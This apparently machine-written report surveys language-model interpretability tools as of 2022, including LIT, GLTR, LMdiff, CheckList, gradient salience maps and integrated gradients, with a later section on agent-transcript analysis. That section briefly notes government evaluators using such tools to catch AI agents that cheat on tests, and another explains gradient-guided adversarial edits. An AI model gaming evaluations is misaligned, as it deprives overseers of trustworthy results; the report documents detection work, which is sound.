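# Interpretability tools for language models as they stood in 2022

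## Language models, their evaluation data and the questions put to them

Interpretability tools for language models are programs that help people understand what a model does, when it fails and why. A language model is a neural network that processes or generates text. Its millions or billions of parameters, or weights, are set by training rather than by hand, and a person learns almost nothing from reading these numbers directly. The tools researchers had built by 2022 ranged from those that colour the words behind a single prediction to those that compute scores over thousands of examples. Belinkov and Glass (2018) pointed out in their survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, that many of the visual methods came from work on images. The differences between text and images determine how much of that work applies to text.

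### The models

In 2022 the term "language model" covered networks that sort text into categories as well as networks that write it. The best-known starting point for a classifier was BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained it to restore hidden words in books and Wikipedia, then trained it further on labelled examples of one task, a step called fine-tuning. One such task was SST-2, which consists of film-review sentences labelled "positive" or "negative" and has about 67,000 training examples. The smaller of their two models, with 110 million parameters, labelled 93.5% of the test sentences correctly, and the larger one 94.9%.

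Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, gave every task the same form, text in and text out. Their model, T5, takes a short prefix that names the task, so the same design can translate, summarise a news article, or classify a sentence by writing out the label as a word. Unlike a BERT classifier, T5 can write a word that isn't one of the labels.

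GPT-2 and GPT-3 continue a given text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web pages. It released only a much smaller version at first, citing concern about malicious uses in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning it. They put an instruction or some worked examples (typically 10 to 100 in the fullest setting) into the text that the model had to continue. This makes GPT-3 a little harder to inspect than a fine-tuned classifier, which has one task and a fixed list of labels. GPT-3's answer depends partly on the wording of the request, so an explanation of the answer has to account for that wording.

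### From a sentence to a probability

In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) tested a fine-tuned BERT on a line from a negative film review: "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Before BERT processes the line, software splits it into tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The software also adds a special marker, which the classifier uses later, to the front of the line.

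The model then represents each token as an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that has 768 entries in the smaller BERT. BERT adds to the embedding one vector for the token's position and another for the input segment it belongs to, so "not" enters the network as a different vector in third place than in tenth.

Twelve layers follow. Each layer gives every token a new vector, again of 768 numbers, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The layers mix information between tokens through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each token contributes to another token's new vector. By the upper layers, the hidden state at "ultimate" can therefore reflect the "not" two words earlier.

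For the prediction itself BERT uses only the last hidden state of the front marker. Call it C. Fine-tuning has added a small matrix W with one row per label, and multiplying C by W gives one score z for each label. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With scores of 2 for "negative" and −1 for "positive", to take invented numbers, the probabilities come out at about 0.95 and 0.05.

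Later sections need three more words. A layer is one stage of the stack, which takes in the vectors from the stage below and passes new ones up. A neuron is a single computing unit within a layer, and its activation is the number it puts out for a given input. A gradient is the list of rates at which some output, such as the score for "negative", changes when each of the numbers going in changes by a tiny amount. If g is the gradient of the score z with respect to an embedding x, then for a small enough step δ

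z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + g · δ

Training uses the gradient of the model's error to adjust the weights. An inspection tool can compute the gradient of a score with respect to the embeddings, without changing the weights, to get a first estimate of how sensitive the score is to each word.

A generator shares most of this path and differs at the end. GPT-2 applies softmax to its whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so that every possible next token gets a probability. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, accordingly write the probability of a text s_1, …, s_n as a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

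p(s_1, …, s_n) = p(s_1) × p(s_2 | s_1) × … × p(s_n | s_1, …, s_{n−1})

Attention in the GPT models runs only backwards, so the hidden state at each word contains no information about later words. In GPT-2, the vector at "not" can't contain information about "ultimate" if "ultimate" comes later in the text, but in BERT it can. T5 combines the two arrangements, with an encoder that processes the whole input in both directions and a decoder that writes the output from left to right.

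### The evaluation set

An evaluation set is a collection of labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to test the model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, illustrate this with three film-review lines and made-up probabilities. "The year's best and most unpredictable comedy" is labelled "positive", and the model gives that label a probability of 0.91. "We never feel anything for these characters" is labelled "negative", and the model gives that label 0.95. "Handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" is also labelled "negative", but the model gives that label only 0.18, so it gets this line wrong and its accuracy on the set is two out of three.

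Researchers could easily guarantee that test data was kept out of training when they fine-tuned a classifier on one collection. This was much harder for a model trained on the web, where test questions may appear. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2's training text included *The Jungle Book*, which supplies part of the test data for a reading benchmark named the Children's Book Test, so they reported results on a different part of the benchmark. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for overlap with their test sets and judged the effect minimal on most of them. For a few where overlap could have inflated the score, they withheld the result or marked it with an asterisk. The same doubt applies to any scores a tool computes for such a model, since the model may be recalling some of the correct answers from its training data.

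### Three questions

Tenney and colleagues built the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), a browser-based program from Google Research, around three questions: why the model made a particular prediction, on what kinds of example it performs poorly, and how the prediction changes when someone alters the input in a controlled way.

The question of why a model made a prediction calls for a local explanation, which accounts for one prediction on one input. For the gangster line, that could be a display of how strongly each word pushed the score towards "negative". The question of when the model performs poorly calls for aggregate analysis, which covers many examples. It could measure accuracy over the whole evaluation set or over a slice, a group of examples that share an attribute. The controlled change can serve either purpose. When Tenney and colleagues deleted "not" from the gangster line,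 BERT's prediction turned strongly positive. That result concerns one sentence, but deleting "not" from every review that contains it and counting how often the prediction flipped would show how the model handles negation.

Aggregate analysis is more modest than what the literature calls global explanation. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) reserves "global" for cases where a person can follow a model's whole logic. Its standard example is a decision tree, a model made of explicit if-then branches. An aggregate figure such as BERT's 93.5% accuracy summarizes the model's performance but doesn't explain its logic.

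Tools also differ in the access they need. Some inspect behaviour by feeding in text and recording the output, which also works with a model on somebody else's server. Others inspect internals, such as hidden states, attention weights or single neurons, and need access to the model itself. Madsen and colleagues grade methods along these lines, from "black-box" methods that only run the model to "white-box" methods that can use every weight and operation. Gradients fall in between, because computing them requires access to the network but the result describes the input words. Either kind of tool can examine one example or many. A map that plots the hidden states of a whole evaluation set as points is an aggregate view of internals, while the edit to the gangster line is a local test of behaviour.

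### How much counts as interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether all of this counts as interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the strictest usage, that of the term "mechanistic interpretability". Under it, research qualifies only if it finds causal mechanisms, at the level of the network's intermediate representations, that explain at least part of how the network turns input into output. This excludes testing a model with input-output pairs and describing the structure of hidden states without intervening on them.

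The case for being strict is that people want explanations to name causes, and researchers can look for causes in a neural network by intervening on any part of it, which they cannot do with a brain. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". A behavioural test shows that the model continues the pattern. A study of its attention heads (the separate units that compute attention within a layer) found that some heads locate an earlier "A" and others retrieve the token that followed it. Researchers could not have learned this from input-output pairs alone, however many they collected.

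Tenney and colleagues use the phrase "model understanding" broadly, to cover metrics and slices as well as salience maps and attention displays. They argue that no single technique suffices for analysis, so a practitioner who forms a hunch from one example has to check it over a dataset before believing it. Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations have to supplement metrics, because metrics cannot cover in advance every way a model might fail. Both groups treat evaluation and explanation as parts of the same task.

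Some of the dispute was more about communities than definitions. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in work on image models, to distinguish the analysis of internal circuits from the saliency maps that then dominated vision research. When the researchers around him turned to language models, others had been studying neurons, attention and hidden states in text models since about 2016. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 review, records the complaint that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods, and their reply that detailed mechanistic accounts gave deeper insight. By 2024, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, people were applying "mechanistic" to any inspection of a model's internals, and sometimes to the entire field of interpretability.

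The rest of this report uses "interpretability" in the wide sense, because the strict definition would leave very little to describe. Supporters of the strict definition are right that a metric locates a failure without explaining it, but their definition would also exclude most displays of attention and hidden states from 2022, since few of those tools tested a causal claim.

### Why methods for images do not simply transfer

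An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values, each of which can be raised or lowered slightly. Stored pixel values are also discrete, as *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) concedes, but the light they record is continuous, and a blend of two close shades is another shade. A language model's vocabulary is a finite set of separate embeddings, and the point halfway between "not" and "the" is a vector that belongs to no word. Researchers can still make continuous changes to text, but only at the embeddings, as *PerturbScore* (2023) notes, whereas in vision they can change the input directly. A gradient computed on text therefore describes small changes that lead to vectors with no corresponding text. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that methods that follow gradients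 to build new inputs tend to produce invalid characters or vectors that match no word when applied to text.

Small changes to text, unlike those usually made to images, can also change the correct answer. Researchers who alter images often cap the change at a small amount ε per pixel, which a person looking at the picture doesn't notice. The correct label stays the same, so if the classifier changes its answer, the new answer is an error. Text has no equivalent cap. Replacing "movie" with "film" and deleting "not" are both one-word edits, but the second reverses the verdict of the review. When Tenney and colleagues removed "not", BERT's prediction flipped, and the new prediction was correct. Anyone who edits text to test a model therefore has to decide what the correct answer is after each edit.

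Text is easier to work with than images in one respect, because it is already divided into words. An explanation needs units that a person can recognise, and a single pixel is not one. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) describes the usual remedy for images, which is to group pixels into patches and test the effect of removing a patch. This leaves a hole, and it is unclear what should fill it. Deleting a word leaves no hole, although the remaining text may be ungrammatical.

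The length of text inputs also causes problems for interpretability tools. Image classifiers usually take pictures scaled to one size, so a tool can average over the same position, such as the top left corner, in all of them. The fifth token of one review does not correspond to the fifth token of another, so tools for text have to match examples by word or by meaning. Inputs range from a few words to, in GPT-3's case, 2,048 tokens, and a display that is readable for a ten-word sentence may be unreadable for a news article.

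A salience map for an image classifier explains one number, the score of one label, but a summary from T5 is a sequence of tokens, each with its own probability. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Analyze NLP Classification Tasks* (2024), whose method measures how strongly each part of an input affects a classifier, leaves generation to future work because somebody must first reduce the generated sequence to a single score. One could use the probability of one chosen token to study a word in the summary, or the sum of the log probabilities of all the tokens to study the summary as a whole.

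Most of these obstacles arise where text enters or leaves the model. Inside the model, text and images look more alike. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains that a transformer can also process images if software cuts each picture into patches and maps each patch to a vector, just as it maps each word to an embedding. Both models then hold rows of vectors. A method that only compares or plots hidden states can therefore be moved from images to text with little alteration, while a method that has to change the input or construct a new one must be rebuilt.

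## Displaying predictions and editing the input

A prediction display shows what a model outputs for one input, usually with the scores of the options the model ranked lower. Its form depends on the type of output.

For a classifier, LIT lists the score of every class, marks the predicted class and shows the correct label if the evaluation set has one, according to the *UI Guide* from PAIR, the Google Research group behind the tool. With two classes, a user can also change the threshold above which LIT counts an example as positive, which is 0.5 by default. At that default, a review that scores 0.51 and one that scores 0.99 get the same label, so the label alone doesn't distinguish a near tie from a firm prediction. In *Model Visualization*, a lecture on such displays, Wu recommends bars for people who need exact values and colour for people who only want a rough comparison.

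Other models label spans, which are stretches of text. A model that looks for people's names in a news article should mark "Alastair Cook" as one span. LIT can draw the model's spans alongside the correct ones, so a user can see when the model has marked only "Cook".

When a model outputs relations between words, they are displayed as a graph. A coreference model, for instance, works out which phrase a pronoun refers to. In an invented example, the graph for "Anna phoned Maria because she was late" might have an arc from "she" to "Anna" with a probability of 0.55 and another to "Maria" with a probability of 0.45. The model's final answer, "Anna", would not show that "Maria" was almost as likely.

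A model that predicts words has tens of thousands of options at each position, so a display can list only the most probable few. Wexler and Tenney (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, describe a demonstration with BERT in which the user hides a word, as in "I took my ___ for a walk", and gets a ranked list of candidates. A text generator produces one such list for every token it writes.

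Each list of predictions depends on the text before it, so a different third word in the sentence would have changed all the later lists. Some programs explore these branches with beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step and extends the most probable ones. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (2018), a debugging tool for translation models, displays the top candidates at each step and the tree of partial translations. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) describes a translation tool from 2017 that already let users alter such a tree. A translator can use the tree to check whether the search considered a better sentence and dropped it, or never considered it.

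### Two displays of token probabilities

A program can also compute next-token probabilities for text that the model didn't write. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, used this to help people recognise machine-written text. For each word x_i, their tool takes the words before it and computes three quantities with a detection model such as GPT-2:

- the probability p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})
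- the rank of x_i in the model's list, where 1 is the most probable word
- the entropy of the whole list, −Σ_w p(w | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) log p(w | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. It is zero when one word has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more words.

GLTR colours each word by its rank in the model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Hovering over a word shows the model's five best guesses. The idea is that generators mostly pick words near the top of their own lists, because text becomes incoherent otherwise, while people use unexpected words more freely. When Gehrmann and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 to inspect a passage from the largest one, most of the generated words were green or yellow and none were purple.

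They also compared articles from three human and three automatic sources. A classifier that used only the share of words in each colour band reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for one based on which words appeared. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen generated text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human-written one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

In a further experiment, 35 students had 90 seconds to judge whether texts were real. They were right 54.2% of the time without the colours and 72.3% with them. The coloured round always came second, after a short tutorial, so practice may account for some of the gain. The method is also less effective when a generator picks more low-ranked words, because its text then looks more human. *DeepTrust* (2022), which considers GLTR for screening financial news, notes that the tool does worse on text from models other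 than BERT and GPT-2.

*LMDIFF* (Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) shows two models' predictions for the same text side by side. It colours each token to show which model gave it the higher probability or the better rank. The tool includes ranks because probabilities depend on a scaling factor β, which multiplies the scores before softmax. With the scores of 2 and −1 from the earlier example, the first label gets a probability of 0.95 when β = 1 and 0.82 when β = 0.5, but it ranks first in both cases.

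Strobelt and colleagues compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it, on 12,102 commonsense questions paired with their correct answers. GPT-2 commonly ranked the correct answer one to five places higher. In one example, GPT-2 ranked it third and DistilGPT-2 ranked it 466th. That example doesn't represent the typical loss from shrinking a model, because LMdiff searches a collection for the texts on which two models differ most. Strobelt and colleagues call this sort of finding "anecdotal evidence" that needs a follow-up statistical study.

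LMdiff can only compare models that split text into the same tokens, so it can't compare GPT-2 with BERT. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) later addressed LMdiff's reliance on chosen examples by sampling texts from a very large space of possible inputs and estimating how many fall at each level of disagreement between two models.

### A faulty summary and its neighbours in the training data

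Tenney and colleagues used LIT's display of next-token probabilities to investigate a mistake T5 made when summarising news stories from the CNN-DM collection. They plotted every summary by its ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, and picked one with a middling score. It contained the faulty phrase "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain". The display showed that T5 had given "by" a probability of 28.7%.

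That probability is high for one token out of a vocabulary of thousands, but it left more than 70% for other tokens. The sentence could easily have continued differently at that point, which a reader could not tell from the finished summary.

To find out where the phrase came from, Tenney and colleagues searched the training data for similar passages, loosely following the procedure of *Seq2Seq-Vis*. The search compares vectors from T5's decoder, the half of the model that generates the output, and returns the training examples with the closest vectors. The 25 closest examples contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. Tenney and colleagues took this to suggest "a strong prior toward our erroneous phrase", meaning that such wording was common enough in the training data to make T5 likely to produce it here.

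The explanation is plausible, but the retrieval doesn't prove it. A search for passages similar to a sentence about a captain will return passages about captains, whatever caused the mistake. A fairer test would be to run the same search for a correct summary about a captain and count the words again. If "former" turned up just as often, the counts would explain little. Even a clear difference would only be a correlation. Establishing the cause would require removing the suspect passages, training T5 on the task again and checking whether the probability of "by" fell.

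Changing the news story takes much less compute than retraining, and anyone with access to the model can do it in a minute. If someone replaced "captain" with "manager" throughout the story and T5 still wrote "by former", the word "captain" in the story could not be triggering the phrase. This tests the influence of the input rather than of the training data.

### Editing by hand and by program

Researchers call this kind of controlled change a counterfactual edit. In LIT, the user edits the text, saves it as a new example, and then pins the original to see the two predictions side by side.

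LIT can also generate edits automatically. Its word replacer applies a rule such as "great → terrible" to the selected sentences. A scrambler shuffles the words to test whether the model depends on word order. Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back to get a paraphrase. If the paraphrase keeps the meaning, the prediction should stay the same.

Adversarial methods look for the edit most likely to change the prediction. One of them, HotFlip, uses gradients to choose a replacement for an influential word. The approximation from the previous section explains why this can work. If g is the gradient of the score at a word with embedding a, replacing it with a word whose embedding is b changes the score by roughly

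g · (b − a)

A program can compute this estimate for the entire vocabulary without running the model on each candidate. The distance between two words is rarely small, however, so finding the real effect still requires running the model on the edited sentence.

When a user makes a replacement such as "terrible" for "good", PAIR advises correcting the label by hand, because otherwise the tool will count a correct prediction as an error.

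### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned such edits into a systematic procedure named CheckList. The tester fills in a grid. Its rows are linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation, typos, names or the order of events, and its columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which should not come out as negative.
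- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the prediction alone, such as replacing one place name with another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a complaint should not make it more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare two predictions, so they don't need correct labels and testers can run them on any collection of real text. Testers write templates such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" to produce simple sentences in bulk, and the software fills the gaps with every combination of words from lists. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, suggests more words for the gaps.

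Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment analysis services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, together with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews. The table gives the percentage of test cases each system failed.

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative word | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
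| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated neutral word | "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Change of opinion | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Different place name | "Cuba" → "Canada" | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
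| Added insult | "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

These are failure rates on test sentences, and Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high rates, so the numbers don't measure how often a service errs on ordinary text. BERT and RoBERTa were also trained on only two labels, which puts them at a disadvantage on neutral sentences. The results on negation are still hard to dismiss, because BERT correctly labelled 91.5% of the film-review sentences with a negation but failed on 84.8% of the simple sentences with the negation at the end. The evaluation set contained plenty of negation, but evidently not enough of this kind to expose the weakness.

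Passing a test shows less about a model than failing one does. The commercial services correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test. BERT failed it, always rating these sentences as negative when they contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and as positive when they contained "Asian" or "straight".

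They then spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the service in the table. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, implemented about 20 with help, and found many bugs it hadn't known about in a product it already tested extensively. There was no comparison group, so it's unclear whether the team found the bugs because of the method or because it spent five hours of concentrated attention on the product.

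A controlled study gave 18 practitioners two hours each, including instructions, to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. One group worked unaided, one received a list of capabilities to test, and one received the list plus templates for generating test cases. The unaided group wrote an average of 5.8 tests per person and found 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth fixing. The averages were 10.2 tests and 5.5 bugs with the list, and 13.5 tests and 6.2 bugs with the list and templates. Templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198, but most of the gain in bugs found came with the list alone. Reminding people what to test apparently mattered more than automating the writing. With six people per group, the effect of templates on the number of bugs found is uncertain. A new rater who had written no tests gave nearly identical severity scores overall.

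### When one edit changes several things

If a tester deletes "not" from "I did not enjoy the flight" and the prediction turns positive, the model may be handling negation correctly, but there are other possible explanations. The simplest is that the model treats "not" as just another unfavourable word, like "awful", so removing it makes the prediction more positive. The edit also turns an ordinary negative sentence into an emphatic one ("I did enjoy the flight"), which is probably rarer in reviews, and moves every later word up one place. Either change could affect the prediction. The flip that Tenney and colleagues got from the gangster line is open to the same doubt.

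The usual remedy is to choose minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the feature under test, for which the rival explanations predict different results. In a test of negation, for example, a model that combines "not" with "poor" should avoid labelling "The food is not poor" negative, while one that adds up unfavourable words should choose that label. Google's service failed on more than half of these sentences, as expected if it adds up words, although other faults could produce the same failures.

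Ribeiro and colleagues got a cleaner result from a BERT model that answers questions about a short passage. Given "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor, the model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. This reversal points to an association between gender and job, because the grammar is identical in all four versions and a general preference for male names or for the first name mentioned would not reverse with the profession.

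A single fill-in-the-blank prompt can miss an association, and different wordings can produce contradictory answers. *KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024) therefore lets users write a template, supply a list of subjects for it and compare BERT's predictions across all the versions.

Making many edits does not remove a difference that all of them share. If every replacement word is rarer than the original, rarity could still explain a change in the prediction, even after a thousand replacements. The 198 cases that a template produces are also variations on one sentence, so they are weaker evidence than 198 sentences from different writers. Words that differ in meaning also differ in other ways, and testers can control only for the differences they think of.

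### Generated text and long transcripts in 2025 and 2026

Both kinds of tool have continued in new forms. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies CheckList's approach to in-context learning, where a model picks up its task from examples in the prompt. *LLMbench* (2026) is a browser-based tool for close reading that shows two models' answers to the same prompt side by side, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o as its example, and can display token probabilities. Because a generator can give a different answer each time, *Beyond One Output* (2026) displays a distribution of answers instead of one.

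Token displays are of little use for agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps with access to tools. A single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (Transluce, *Analyzing long agent transcripts*), and nobody can read many transcripts of that length. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that uses a language model to summarise transcripts, group them and search them for a behaviour that the user describes.

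In one case, Docent showed that GPT-4o had tried to use software packages that were missing from InterCode, a benchmark for tasks such as those used to assess cyber risk. When Transluce added the packages, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. This counterfactual edit changed the agent's surroundings instead of its text. The evidence is stronger than in the T5 case because Transluce changed the suspected cause and measured the result. Transluce based a later finding on a comparison, described in a notice on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than GPT-5 Codex on the Terminal-Bench benchmark, which Transluce attributes to time-outs in 49% of GPT-5.1 Codex's runs, compared with 29% of GPT-5 Codex's. Running both models again with a longer time limit would test that explanation directly.

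Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) proposes a framework for making language models' analyses of text verifiable. A plan separates database queries, which always return the same result, from steps in which a language model interprets the text. Transluce's *Docent Agent* produces reports that cite every run behind each claim. Government evaluators have adopted similar tools. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* how it uses them to catch agents that cheat on its tests. It has also published a procedure, with the UK AI Security Institute and others, in which evaluators design, validate and revise an automatic scanner for a behaviour before relying on its results.

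## Salience maps, from pixels to words

A salience map scores every part of the input for its influence on one prediction, whereas an edit tests one change at a time. Maps usually display the scores as colours, so a map of the gangster line might show "not" in a strong colour and "movie" in a faint one. Researchers adapted the method from image classifiers. To use it on text, they had to decide how to turn a vector into one score for a word and what to count as an absent word. Both choices can change which words a map highlights.

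### Gradients of an image classifier

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a classifier simple enough to read directly. Suppose the score of a class is a weighted sum of pixel values:

S(I) = w · I + b

Here, I is the image written as a list of numbers, w has one weight for each number, and b is a constant. The size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but for small changes to an image, the gradient of S can replace w.

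A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so the gradient also has three entries per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three. A single backward pass through the network gives the whole map.

To test whether the maps highlighted the right object, the researchers entered a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. They used each map to separate the object from its background, then drew a box around it. With five guesses per image, their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their network was trained only on labels for whole images, while the winner's was also trained on the marked positions of objects.

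That is a good result for a by-product of classification, but finding the object is a different task from explaining the prediction. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water, which would be an error under the competition's rules.

### The move to text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the same calculation to sentiment classifiers, where the basic unit of input is a word vector instead of a pixel. They measured the salience of each embedding entry e as |∂S/∂e|, the size of the derivative of the correct label's score S. They displayed these values as a grid with a row for each word and a column for each of the embedding's 60 entries.

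"Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP" compared three networks that read a sentence word by word: a simple recurrent network, which carries one summary vector forward; an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the summary keeps; and an LSTM that reads in both directions. For "I hate the movie", the word "hate" had high salience in all three networks, and the other words had almost none in the two-way LSTM.

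The method had a problem with a longer sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simple recurrent network's grid showed high scores only in the second clause and almost nothing for "I hate the movie", yet the network correctly labelled the sentence very negative. When Li and colleagues gave the network the second clause alone, it labelled it positive with high confidence, so the first clause must have decided the original prediction despite its low scores. They concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for strongly non-linear networks.

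Other early users of salience maps had no such check. *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) applied them to a classifier that judged the politeness of requests written on Wikipedia. In one request, the map gave some weight to "please" and "could you" but much more to "help", presumably, according to the paper, because such requests are essentially asking for help. That may be right, but a reader can find a reason for almost any highlighted word.

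The method spread partly because it was easy to use. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) notes that most deep-learning software can compute the derivatives with a single call.

### One score per word

A grid with 60 columns is readable for a four-word sentence, but BERT's embeddings have 768 entries. Tools therefore reduce each word's gradient to one number. Let x_i be the embedding of the i-th token, f(x) the score of the label for the whole input x, and g_i the gradient of f with respect to x_i. Both x_i and g_i have d entries. Two common reductions are the gradient norm and gradient times input:

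gradient norm: s_i = ‖g_i‖ = √(g_i1² + … + g_id²)

gradient times input: s_i = g_i · x_i = g_i1 x_i1 + … + g_id x_id

If a word has the two-entry embedding (1, −1) and the gradient (2, 2), its gradient norm is √8, or about 2.83, but the dot product of the gradient and the embedding is 2 − 2 = 0. A map based on the gradient norm therefore strongly colours a word that a map based on the dot product leaves blank.

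The norm and the dot product are both correct, but they measure different things. The norm measures how steeply the score changes when the embedding moves in the direction that affects it most. The dot product estimates how much the score would change if the zero vector replaced the embedding. In the example, that replacement would have roughly no effect, although moving the embedding towards some other vector could have a large one. The norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against the label.

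Other tools add up the absolute values of the entries, or take their plain average, so that positive and negative entries cancel out. Maps from different methods can differ widely. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four methods on one prediction by a BERT sentiment classifier. The word "eastwood" had the highest score under the gradient norm, the lowest under gradient times input and under LIME, and a middling one under integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model associated actors' names with a label could not have told from these maps whether the sentence supported the suspicion.

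### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients can also miss an influence that is already complete. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one number:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

If a model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at x = 2 is 0. The gradient norm and gradient times input therefore both give x a score of 0, although x is the only input and has raised the output from 0 to 1. This is called saturation. A sentiment classifier may behave similarly on a review with five insults, where a small change to any one of them barely changes the output.

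Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and collects the gradient along the way. For the j-th number in the input, the score is

IG_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_j dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with x = 2 and x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. For text, a tool adds up the scores of all the entries in a word's embedding, which gives one signed score per word.

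The software approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness, and users can check the calculation by adding up the scores. The method also has implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, even if they work differently inside.

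Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. For f(x, y) = min(x, y), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x. The Shapley value, a rule from economics that SHAP also uses, attributes half to x and half to y. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

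### What counts as an absent word

For a classifier of photographs, a black image is a plausible baseline. It is a valid picture, it shows no object, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that the classifier's scores for it are close to zero. But it is not the only candidate, since an image of random noise also shows no object. Another drawback is that the factor x_j − x′_j is zero for any black pixel, so the method can never give such a pixel credit, even in a photograph of a black cat.

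Text has no obvious equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for image models. Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding in the baseline to zero, though they conceded that no valid text corresponds to this. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents complete unimportance.

Bastings and colleagues list other candidates, such as the average embedding, the token that stands for unknown words, and the mask token that hides a word from BERT during pretraining. All are open to objection. The average embedding doesn't correspond to any word, and the unknown-word token still indicates an unfamiliar word. Fine-tuning on a task such as sentiment doesn't use the mask token, so the classifier may respond to it unpredictably.

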